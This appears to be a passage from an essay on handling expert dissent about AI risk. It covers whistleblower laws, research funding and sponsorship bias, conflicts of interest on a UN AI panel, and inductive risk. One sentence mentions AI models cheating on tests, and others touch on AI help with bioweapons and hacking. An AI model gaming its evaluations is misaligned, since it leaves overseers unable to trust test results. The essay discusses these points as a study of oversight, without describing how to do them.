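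A good record on similar questions is useful where one exists. Someone who correctly predicted how current models would cheat on tests deserves more attention when she predicts how the next ones will. A famous scientist's discoveries are weaker evidence of good judgment on a question that has little to do with them.

People with a stake in the answer can still be right, but their claims need closer checking. Coxon left before his equity vested, which removed one reason for him to exaggerate Anthropic's importance. He still had a financial interest in a competitor, and his post drew more than 115 million views, attention that some people would value more than money. The people who answered him, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, also had interests. A simple test is whether someone is arguing against their own interest. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan passes that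 test, unlike a company's assurance that its product is safe.

Finally, a dissenter should respond to objections and be open about how she reached her conclusion. Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or derail civilisation at about one in three. According to NDTV Profit, he said this was an intuition, not the output of a model. Saying so makes him more trustworthy, but nobody can check a number based on intuition. Turner said he had left over a Pentagon deal that he believed broke the company's commitments. That may be a good reason to resign, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is one in three. NDTV Profit gives only his account of the deal.

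### Useful and obstructive dissent

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that scientists rely on assumptions they don't notice, and that people who don't share those assumptions are the most likely to expose them. On her account, objectivity requires a community with public places for criticism, members who change their views in response, shared standards of evidence, and a reasonably equal hearing for qualified people. An AI company that lets staff object in an internal forum but never changes its plans would meet only the first of these conditions. The conditions also apply to dissenters, who have to respond to criticism of their own views.

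Others worry about dissent that wastes time and delays action. In a 2015 paper on climate scepticism, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that dissent can damage science when the research behind it breaks accepted standards, it protects producers from a loss at the public's expense, and wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would have severe consequences. Scientists may then spend their time answering poor objections, or avoid the subject because of the attacks it brings.

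Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has a reliable way to identify harmful dissent. Motives are hard to observe and honest researchers disagree about standards, so an attempt to suppress harmful dissent could also silence good dissent. They also think people often reject a policy because they distrust the experts or have different values, and that removing the dissenters would not win those people over.

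Both sides can cite the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies spent decades promoting doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and a 1969 industry memo contained the words "Doubt is our product". For people who fear obstruction, this is the clearest example of dissent that led to deaths. But the companies also concealed their own evidence. In the 1990s Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, broke a confidentiality agreement to speak publicly about what the company knew. Suppressing dissent would have helped the company keep that information secret.

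The statistician Ronald Fisher is a harder case. In the late 1950s he argued that a genetic trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He had an outstanding record, but he was also a smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a trait that explained all of that difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a trait.

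Fisher's objection was worth answering, and researchers still use Cornfield's method to test whether a hidden cause could explain a result. Fisher's conflict of interest was a reason to check his argument carefully, but it didn't show that the argument was wrong. The obstruction came from the companies, which kept demanding more proof after scientists had answered him. The case supports both de Melo-Martín and Intemann's warning against suppressing dissent and Biddle and Leuschner's argument that dissent can do harm.

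With AI, it's less obvious which answer serves a company's interest. A developer can gain by playing down a danger that might lead to regulation, or by exaggerating the power of its product. Coxon anticipated suspicion of exaggeration when he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

### Making dissent cheaper

#### Anonymous answers

The easiest remedy is to ask people what they think without recording their names. A secret ballot of the 40 panel members would count all ten dissenters if they trusted it to stay secret. In a small group, however, members may fear that others will recognise their wording or guess how they voted.

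A method called randomised response offers more protection. Each member secretly tosses a coin, answers "I disagree" on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. A recorded disagreement then reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it. If a panel of 40 has ten dissenters, the organiser should expect 25 such answers, ten from the dissenters and 15 from the 30 members who agree. Doubling 25 and subtracting 40 gives the number of dissenters. But chance could easily move that estimate by 11 in either direction, so the method works for a survey of thousands but is nearly useless for a panel of 40.

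Anonymity also makes criticism harder to evaluate, because readers can't check the critic's expertise or interests. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting reasons along with votes and publishing them without names.

#### Assigned critics and minority reports

An organisation can appoint someone to argue against a proposal, which removes much of the personal risk of dissent because everyone knows it's her job. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's (1986) experiments with business students, groups that used an assigned critic or a structured debate made better recommendations than groups told to reach consensus. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to work together again, which helps explain why organisations seldom use assigned critics or structured debate.

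An assigned critic may still be a poor substitute for a sincere one. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups produced more and better ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. These were short laboratory tasks, and nobody appears to have tested the difference on AI risk panels. Even sincere opponents may not change anyone's mind, as the adversarial collaboration of 2023 showed.

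A signed minority report preserves a dissenter's reasons but does little to protect the dissenter from the consequences of disagreeing. Everyone can see who wrote it, so it mainly helps people who were already willing to speak.

#### Whistleblower protection

Laws can reduce the risk of losing a job, though they can't prevent ostracism. The table shows where two laws and a pending American bill stood in late 2026.

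| Law or bill | Status | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | State Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
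| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Covers the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former workers and others | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Employer or authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Pending in early November 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or substantial dangers to the public | People inside the company or the government |

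Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists SB 53 as in force. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, once an employee shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. This could help settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of its safety executive. A judge deciding on a temporary order must also consider the chilling effect on other employees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

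SB 53's coverage is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people eligible. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that covers reports of illegal conduct. Coxon trained models, so he probably would not have qualified for SB 53's special protection. He also posted his warning on X, and SB 53 doesn't protect public disclosures.

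The European rules cover more people. Koivula and Koch describe them in a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. If a worker is punished after making a report, the employer has to show that the punishment was unrelated to it. She can go public if the company or authorities fail to act within set deadlines, or if she reasonably believes there is imminent danger to the public. But her report must concern a suspected breach of EU law. Koivula and Koch say it's unclear whether this covers risks from AI that a company uses only internally, where some of the most serious dangers could first appear. They warn that some member states have put the directive into national law poorly.

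The EU's AI Office has a reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to report on follow-up within three months. New York's Attorney General has invited AI workers to file confidential complaints about unsafe or illegal conduct, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Neither channel prevents employers from retaliating, so people who use them have to rely on the legal protection available to them.

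The American bill would fill part of the gap, because it covers serious dangers even when no law has been broken, but it offers whistleblowers no financial reward. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far, and say it would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September.

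Evidence from other industries suggests that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. Koivula and Koch credit a programme that pays whistleblowers, run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, with enabling more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Rewards would also be harder to design for AI safety, because a warning that prevents a disaster doesn't recover any money to share.

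There is little evidence yet on how well the AI laws work. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year. Few reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that staff are still afraid to report, and an anonymous survey of employees would help show which.

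## Funding research when experts disagree

No funder can pay for every study that might settle part of a dispute over AI. An anonymous survey of a company's staff is cheap, but a laboratory trial with several hundred novices and the latest AI models would probably cost millions of dollars. Experts who disagree about the risks also often disagree about which studies matter. The source of the money needs checking too, because sponsors can influence what researchers find and report.

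### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do with a study's results than without them. By this measure, a study is worth paying for only if at least one of its possible results would change a decision.

Suppose a government is considering a screening rule for suppliers of genetic material that would cost $100 million. The rule would prevent expected harm worth $400 million if AI gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, and none if it doesn't. It therefore pays for itself only if the chance that AI gives such help is above 25%. Officials put the chance at 20%, so without more evidence they would not adopt the rule.

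They could first fund a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the help if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%, and the rule would then bring a net gain of $300 million. The chance of a false alarm is 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%, and the government would then waste $100 million. The trial is worth:

0.18 × $300 million − 0.04 × $100 million = $50 million

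A weaker trial would be worth much less. The 2025 trial of novices had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With that statistical power, the trial in this example would be worth $17.6 million, so officials should be willing to pay up to $32 million more for the stronger one. The stronger trial's value would also fall, from $50 million to $14 million, if its results came so late that the rule could prevent only half the harm.

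The value also depends on what the decision-maker believes beforehand.

| Chance that AI helps, before the trial | After an alarm | After no alarm | Decision | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | No rule either way | Nothing |
| 20% | 82% | 3% | Rule only after an alarm | $50 million |
| 90% | 99% | 49% | Rule either way | Nothing |

Neither a confident sceptic nor a confident pessimist would pay for this trial to guide her own decision, because only someone who is undecided would find it useful for that. People who are already sure may still want to fund research to persuade others, but they then have a reason to prefer a design that favours their side.

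All the inputs to the calculation are guesses, and a funder can get almost any answer by changing the estimate of how much harm the rule would prevent. The calculation is most useful for identifying studies that would not affect any decision. It tends to undervalue basic research, whose results may matter for decisions nobody is considering yet.

### Panels, portfolios and single funders

Public funders usually ask a panel of specialists to score proposals. Specialists can spot weak methods, and using several of them means applicants don't depend on one person's taste. But reviewers often disagree. In a 2018 experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications that the NIH had funded, and found almost no agreement between reviewers of the same application. The applications were all fairly good, so they were harder than usual to tell apart.

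In a divided field, averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. A proposal that gets 10 out of 10 from one reviewer and 2 from another loses to one that gets 7 from both. The first might be a study that only people worried about extinction, or only sceptics, consider worthwhile.

A funder can instead split the money between rival views. Suppose there is a 70% chance that better training is the way to make AI safe and a 30% chance that better monitoring is. Suppose also that progress grows with the square root of spending, so quadrupling the budget doubles the progress. Spending everything on training then gives an expected 0.70 units of useful progress. An even split gives 0.71, and the best split, with 84% for training and 16% for monitoring, gives 0.76. Under these assumptions, the funder does best by giving the minority view some of the money, but less than an equal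 share.

A single funder can decide faster than a panel and support an idea that most specialists would reject. But that funder's mistakes affect the whole programme, and rejected applicants may have nowhere else to apply.

### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

Funders who worry about their own blind spots can pay people to challenge their views. The Future Fund, financed mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried this in September 2022. Prizes for philosophical work already existed (Daily Nous, *Change Their Minds, Win Money*, 2022), but this fund offered to pay people who changed its own estimates.

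The Future Fund put the chance of someone developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at 20%. It estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because people lost control of AGI. The fund offered $1.5 million to anyone who moved either estimate below 3% or above 75%, smaller sums for smaller changes, and $200,000 for significant original analysis. Because its own staff would judge whether they had changed their minds, it planned to have a panel of superforecasters check how reasonable they were being.

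These rules rewarded persuasion more than accuracy. An entrant with a brilliant but mistaken argument could win $1.5 million, while one who carefully confirmed the fund's estimates would win far less. Nobody collected a prize. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

Open Philanthropy said it planned a successor to the Future Fund's contest because it wanted to keep testing its own arguments about AI. It offered a total of $225,000 for six winning entries (Open Philanthropy, 2023) and hoped the money would encourage people who had started work for the earlier contest to publish it. A panel of staff judged how much each essay informed their thinking, and there was no fixed payment for moving a probability by a given amount.

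Most of the winners, including Bates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that AGI was further off or less dangerous than many people in the field believed. The judges said they did not endorse every argument and had rewarded some essays for clearly stating a conclusion they disagreed with. Open Philanthropy announced no revised probability or budget with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the $225,000 contest changed any grants. A funder could make such a contest easier to evaluate by publishing its estimates and spending plans before and after it.

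### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table lists some of the larger or better-documented sums for research and testing. The figures come from the funders' announcements, except for the last row, which comes from the budget law.

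| Funder | Sum | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | 2025 | One call for technical safety research |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | 2025 | Testing and research |
| The institute's Alignment Project | £27 million | February 2026 | Grants for alignment research, starting with 60 projects |
| European AI Office | About €9 million | 2025 | Contracts for outside help in assessing AI models |
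| US National Science Foundation and partners | $20 million | 2023 | University research on safe learning systems |
| US Congress | Up to $10 million | 2024 | The federal AI safety institute, since renamed |

These figures can't be added up, because they cover different periods and some of the money passes through more than one organisation. Some programmes also combine public and private funding. Open Philanthropy contributed to the National Science Foundation's programme. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support it.

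Developers probably spend more on safety research than most of these funders, but they seldom publish totals, and they decide for themselves what counts as safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the work, that the team never received close to that amount.

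Developers may soon become the largest source of charitable money as well. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, without setting a deadline. A year later Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together direct roughly 20% of the company's shares to public purposes, or $20 billion for every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave about $4 billion to all its causes in its first decade.

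Only part of this money will go to research on AI risk, and Anthropic has not yet explained who will govern the fund. It has ruled out spending the fund's equity on lobbying or political donations. But the fund's wealth will depend on the company's share price, so researchers who rely on it may hesitate to publish findings that could hurt the company. The fund is likely to cover AI's effect on jobs, for which Anthropic had already promised $200 million. Researchers may therefore take a developer's money to study whether developers' products caused the shortage of junior jobs.

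### When estimates change budgets

A disputed estimate influenced Open Philanthropy's early spending on AI. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave this as one reason to make AI risk a priority and spend more on it, and also argued that few others were funding the subject. That August Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million.

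Low estimates of AI risk had no visible effect on Open Philanthropy's funding. It announced no cut after superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% in a 2022 tournament or after sceptics put it at 0.12% in a 2023 adversarial collaboration, and in 2025 it opened a $40 million call for research proposals.

Funding research on AI risk need not mean ignoring the evidence. If the risk that AI kills everyone is 0.12%, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people is 9.6 million. If $100 million of research reduced that risk by a thousandth of its size, it would save 9,600 lives on average, at about $10,400 each. American regulators routinely accept costs of more than $10 million for each life saved. At the concerned group's median estimate of 20%, the cost would be about $60 a life, but the spending would be justified at either level of risk.

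The weakest assumption is that $100 million of research would reduce the risk by a thousandth, because nobody knows how large the reduction would be. If it were only a billionth, the cost per life saved would be about $10 billion on the sceptic's estimate and about $60 million on the concerned group's. A funder in this position would learn more from studies of whether safety research works than from another survey about the size of the risk.

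### What sponsorship does to medical evidence

Medicine has the best measurements of what happens when someone with an interest in the answer pays for a study. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that industry did not sponsor. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same.

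Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. On most standard checks, the sponsored studies did as well as the others, and they did better at concealing who had received the treatment. But a company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, or fail to publish a disappointing result. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive.

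Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because companies are more likely to pay for a large trial when a drug already looks promising. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. Readers can guard against this by checking the results before relying on the conclusions.

No comparable review appears to exist for AI, so nobody knows how much sponsorship shifts findings about AI risk. Even a modest shift would matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose independent testers pass 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, while a developer's testers pass 95% and 60%. A pass from the independent testers triples the odds that a model is safe, but a pass from the developer's testers multiplies them by only about 1.6. A failure from either group is strong evidence of danger, and slightly stronger from the developer's testers.

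### Company money and safety philanthropy

Companies now build AI and do much of the research on it. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By 2020, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. These figures show where the equipment and people are, but they don't measure bias in the findings.

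A company that controls the data can influence research even when it doesn't pay the researchers. Before the 2020 American election, Facebook's parent company, now Meta, let a group of outside academics design experiments on its platforms. Meta covered the costs, but the academics were not paid and had the final say over what they published. One study found that showing users posts in chronological order instead of the usual feed did not measurably reduce political polarisation over three months. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics could ask only about data they knew existed, while Meta's staff knew what was available.

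In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported that Meta had temporarily changed its usual feed during the experiment to limit misinformation. The academics had therefore compared the alternative feed with an unusual version of Meta's own. AI researchers have the same problem if a developer changes its model or filters partway through a study without telling them.

Safety philanthropy has a different weakness in that so much of it comes from one source. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety came from Tuna and Moskovitz. He listed kinds of work they no longer supported, including Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems could be conscious. When the two donors leave a subject, few other funders can replace them.

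Philanthropists can also have close ties to developers. When Open Philanthropy announced that it had promised OpenAI $30 million, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz was one of its early investors.

The table puts the same questions to both kinds of money.

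| Question | A developer's money | A safety foundation's money |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer suits the payer? | Usually that its product is safe, sometimes that it is impressively powerful | That the risk is large enough to justify earlier grants; some donors also own shares in developers |
| What does the payer control? | Often the model, the usage records and the terms of access | Whether a research group survives, but seldom the data |
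| Which findings are most likely to be missing? | Those that would delay a release | Those that the risk is small, because people who think so seldom apply |
| Can outsiders check the work? | Only if the developer lets them | Usually, if the researchers publish their methods and data |

Funding from AI developers deserves closer scrutiny than funding from foundations, because developers have more to gain financially and more control over the evidence. But the foundations' critics have a fair point about who applies and who gets funded. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for supporting the adversarial collaboration and awarding prizes for sceptical essays, since both produced arguments against its own position.

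It is often easier to find people's ties to private interests than to show that those ties affected their decisions. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) described an investigation of members' backgrounds, which concluded that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce, the government body that later became the UK AI Security Institute. Such backgrounds give people an opportunity to influence decisions. To show that they used it, an investigator would need to find a decision that is hard to explain otherwise, or a pattern of findings that differs from the findings of people without such ties.

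### The UN panel's donors

In September 2026 the same outlet published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The article alleged that the UN's scientific panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and named OpenAI and Anthropic.

The panel's disclosures support part of this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The fund is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network. In 2024 the Omidyar Network announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a notice in The Guardian quoted in BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026). The notice didn't give the size of the stake. BizPac Review, a conservative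 outlet, was criticising The Guardian, which had taken Omidyar money for a series on AI and hadn't at first mentioned the Anthropic investment.

One of the panel's four donors had a financial interest in a company that the panel assesses. The donor list doesn't establish a similar tie to OpenAI, and a shared donor doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The UN reportedly acknowledged conflicts of interest, which is much weaker than admitting influence.

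The panel has not published enough for outsiders to judge how serious the conflict is. Two months before Ahmed's article, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that the panel gave no amounts or conditions for the donations, did not separate money from in-kind help, and did not publish its members' declarations of interest. Readers can't tell whether Omidyar paid 1% of the costs or most of them. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that their laboratory receives EU and foundation grants.

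The UN's rules cover members more closely than donors. The UN General Assembly (2025) required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed. An early draft (United Nations, 2025) had only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "potential and perceived" conflicts as well as actual ones. The next draft made disclosure compulsory and dropped those words. Neither version would have obliged Omidyar to declare its shares, because the disclosure rules apply to candidates.

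Some panel members have more direct interests than a donor's shareholding. Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind, whose parent company competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. LawZero's early donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic. Panel members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so most need to keep their other jobs. Governments can have interests too. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

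A company can also influence an assessment without paying anyone, by supplying the evidence. The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* objects that the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rest on two Anthropic pages and a post by one of the company's partners. Tucker and colleagues make the broader complaint that the panel warned about developers testing their own models but relied heavily on evidence from developers. These criticisms seem more serious than the one about donors, because they concern specific passages that readers can check.

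### Safeguards and their limits

A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and someone else decides how to spend it. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to use one so that no donor can be linked with a particular result. The Health Effects Institute, an American research body, has worked this way since 1980, getting roughly half its core funding from the government and half from vehicle manufacturers. When industry disputed two influential studies that linked air pollution to early deaths, the institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings, and the regulator and the industry could both accept the result even though they distrusted each other.

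Pooling donations doesn't help much if all the donors want the same thing. AI companies and foundations set up a joint AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in 2023, but perhaps no donor to such a fund would want a study of whether AI companies should exist in their present form. Donors can also stop contributing, so a compulsory levy would protect the fund better than voluntary gifts.

Disclosure helps readers look for bias, but they seldom know how much to discount what they read. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and $24 when they had to disclose it. The estimators did not discount the advice enough, so their estimates were less accurate when the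 incentive was disclosed. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

Public bodies also differ in how much they disclose about their members' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend full publication for the UN panel.

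Recusal goes further by keeping people with a conflict out of the relevant discussion, but it works only if someone recognises the conflict. The IPCC's committee reported in March 2026 that it had found no conflicts among the people writing its next assessment. A Guardian investigation then identified 20 cases of strong concern among the 223 lead authors working on the part about reducing emissions, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. One of them works for the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the IPCC listed him under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post.

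The UN panel doesn't seem to have clear rules for such cases yet. Governments couldn't agree on its procedures when they created it, so they left them undefined, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Strict recusal would deprive a panel of expertise, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for a developer or used to. A panel could let them answer questions but not write the conclusions about their own company.

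Registering a study's main outcome in advance, as the researchers did in the 2025 trial of novices, makes failures harder to hide. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large trials of heart treatments funded by a branch of the NIH. Before registration became the norm in 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes may have contributed, but a fall from 57% to 8% suggests that some of the earlier results were unsound. Registration doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing an easy question, though, and researchers studying AI may have to alter their plans when a developer withdraws the model they are testing.

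Guaranteed access for outsiders is the safeguard AI research most lacks. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Companies can ask regulators to limit requests that threaten trade secrets or security. The law does not cover AI models as such, and most researchers who want to test a frontier model beyond its public version still need its developer's permission.

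OpenAI and Anthropic now call for outside checks on advanced AI while developing private oversight systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). If a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to avoid displeasing it. A public body could instead choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all large developers, and let them publish without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. The evaluators would then depend on that body, so it would need to publish whom it chose and why.

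## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

Even independent, well-funded research leaves some doubt about a risk. Anyone who has to act must decide how much doubt to accept, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but Richard Rudner had set out the main argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Deciding how much evidence is enough therefore involves a value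 judgement, even if the scientist doesn't realise she is making one.

The usual 5% significance level is a standard of this kind. The earlier screening rule for suppliers of genetic material had a 20% chance of preventing $400 million of harm. The weaker trial had a 36% chance of detecting that AI helps novices and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the researchers accept a 20% chance of a false alarm, the same trial's chance of detecting the help rises to about 67%.

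Researchers can't choose the better standard without knowing what the rule costs. If it costs $100 million, the looser standard is better, because it raises the value of the trial from $17.6 million to about $24 million. At $200 million, the stricter standard is better, because the trial is worth $6.4 million under it and nothing under the looser standard, where an alarm would no longer be convincing enough to justify the rule.

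### Should scientists just report probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who plans to inoculate children needs to be surer of this than a vet who plans to inoculate monkeys, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey would have the scientist give both the same probability and let each decide whether to use the vaccine. By the same reasoning, a panel on AI would publish its probability of a catastrophe and leave governments to decide what action that justifies.

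Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

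The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report, and that the people who use the probability never see those choices. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical researchers, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists couldn't agree how to classify some of the slides, so they voted.

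Pathologists can make dioxin look safer than it may be by calling every doubtful slide harmless, or more dangerous by calling every one cancerous. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but pathologists could recognise the rats on high doses by other damage to their livers. Their classifications affected policy, since Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

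People who test AI models face similar choices when they decide whether a vague answer about a virus counts as dangerous help. If a developer treats all such answers as harmless, an official who sees only the final figure can't correct for that choice. The developer could publish the result under both classifications. This would answer much of Douglas's objection and leave the decision to the official. But ten such choices with two options each would produce 1,024 sets of results, so testers still have to judge which choices matter.

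Hicks, Magnus and Wright argue in *Reply to MacGillivray* that inductive risk arises in any inference where the evidence could be right and the conclusion wrong, though some critics treat it as a problem of significance tests. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for practical reasons, science advisers can't avoid value judgements. For example, an IPCC author who thinks a probability is around 66% has to decide whether to call it "likely", and a government may respond differently if she does. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a sensible aim for AI panels, as long as they explain the choices behind their figures.

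### The action threshold

Once an official has a probability, she can compare the expected results of acting and not acting. Jeffrey used the standard rule for such comparisons, which is to choose the action with the higher expected value. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss a measure would avert on average, and C the cost of the measure. The expected loss without the measure is p × L. With the measure, the expected loss and cost together are p × L × (1 − s) + C. Acting is better when:

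p × L × s > C, or p > C ÷ (L × s)

The right-hand side of the second version is the action threshold, the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost.

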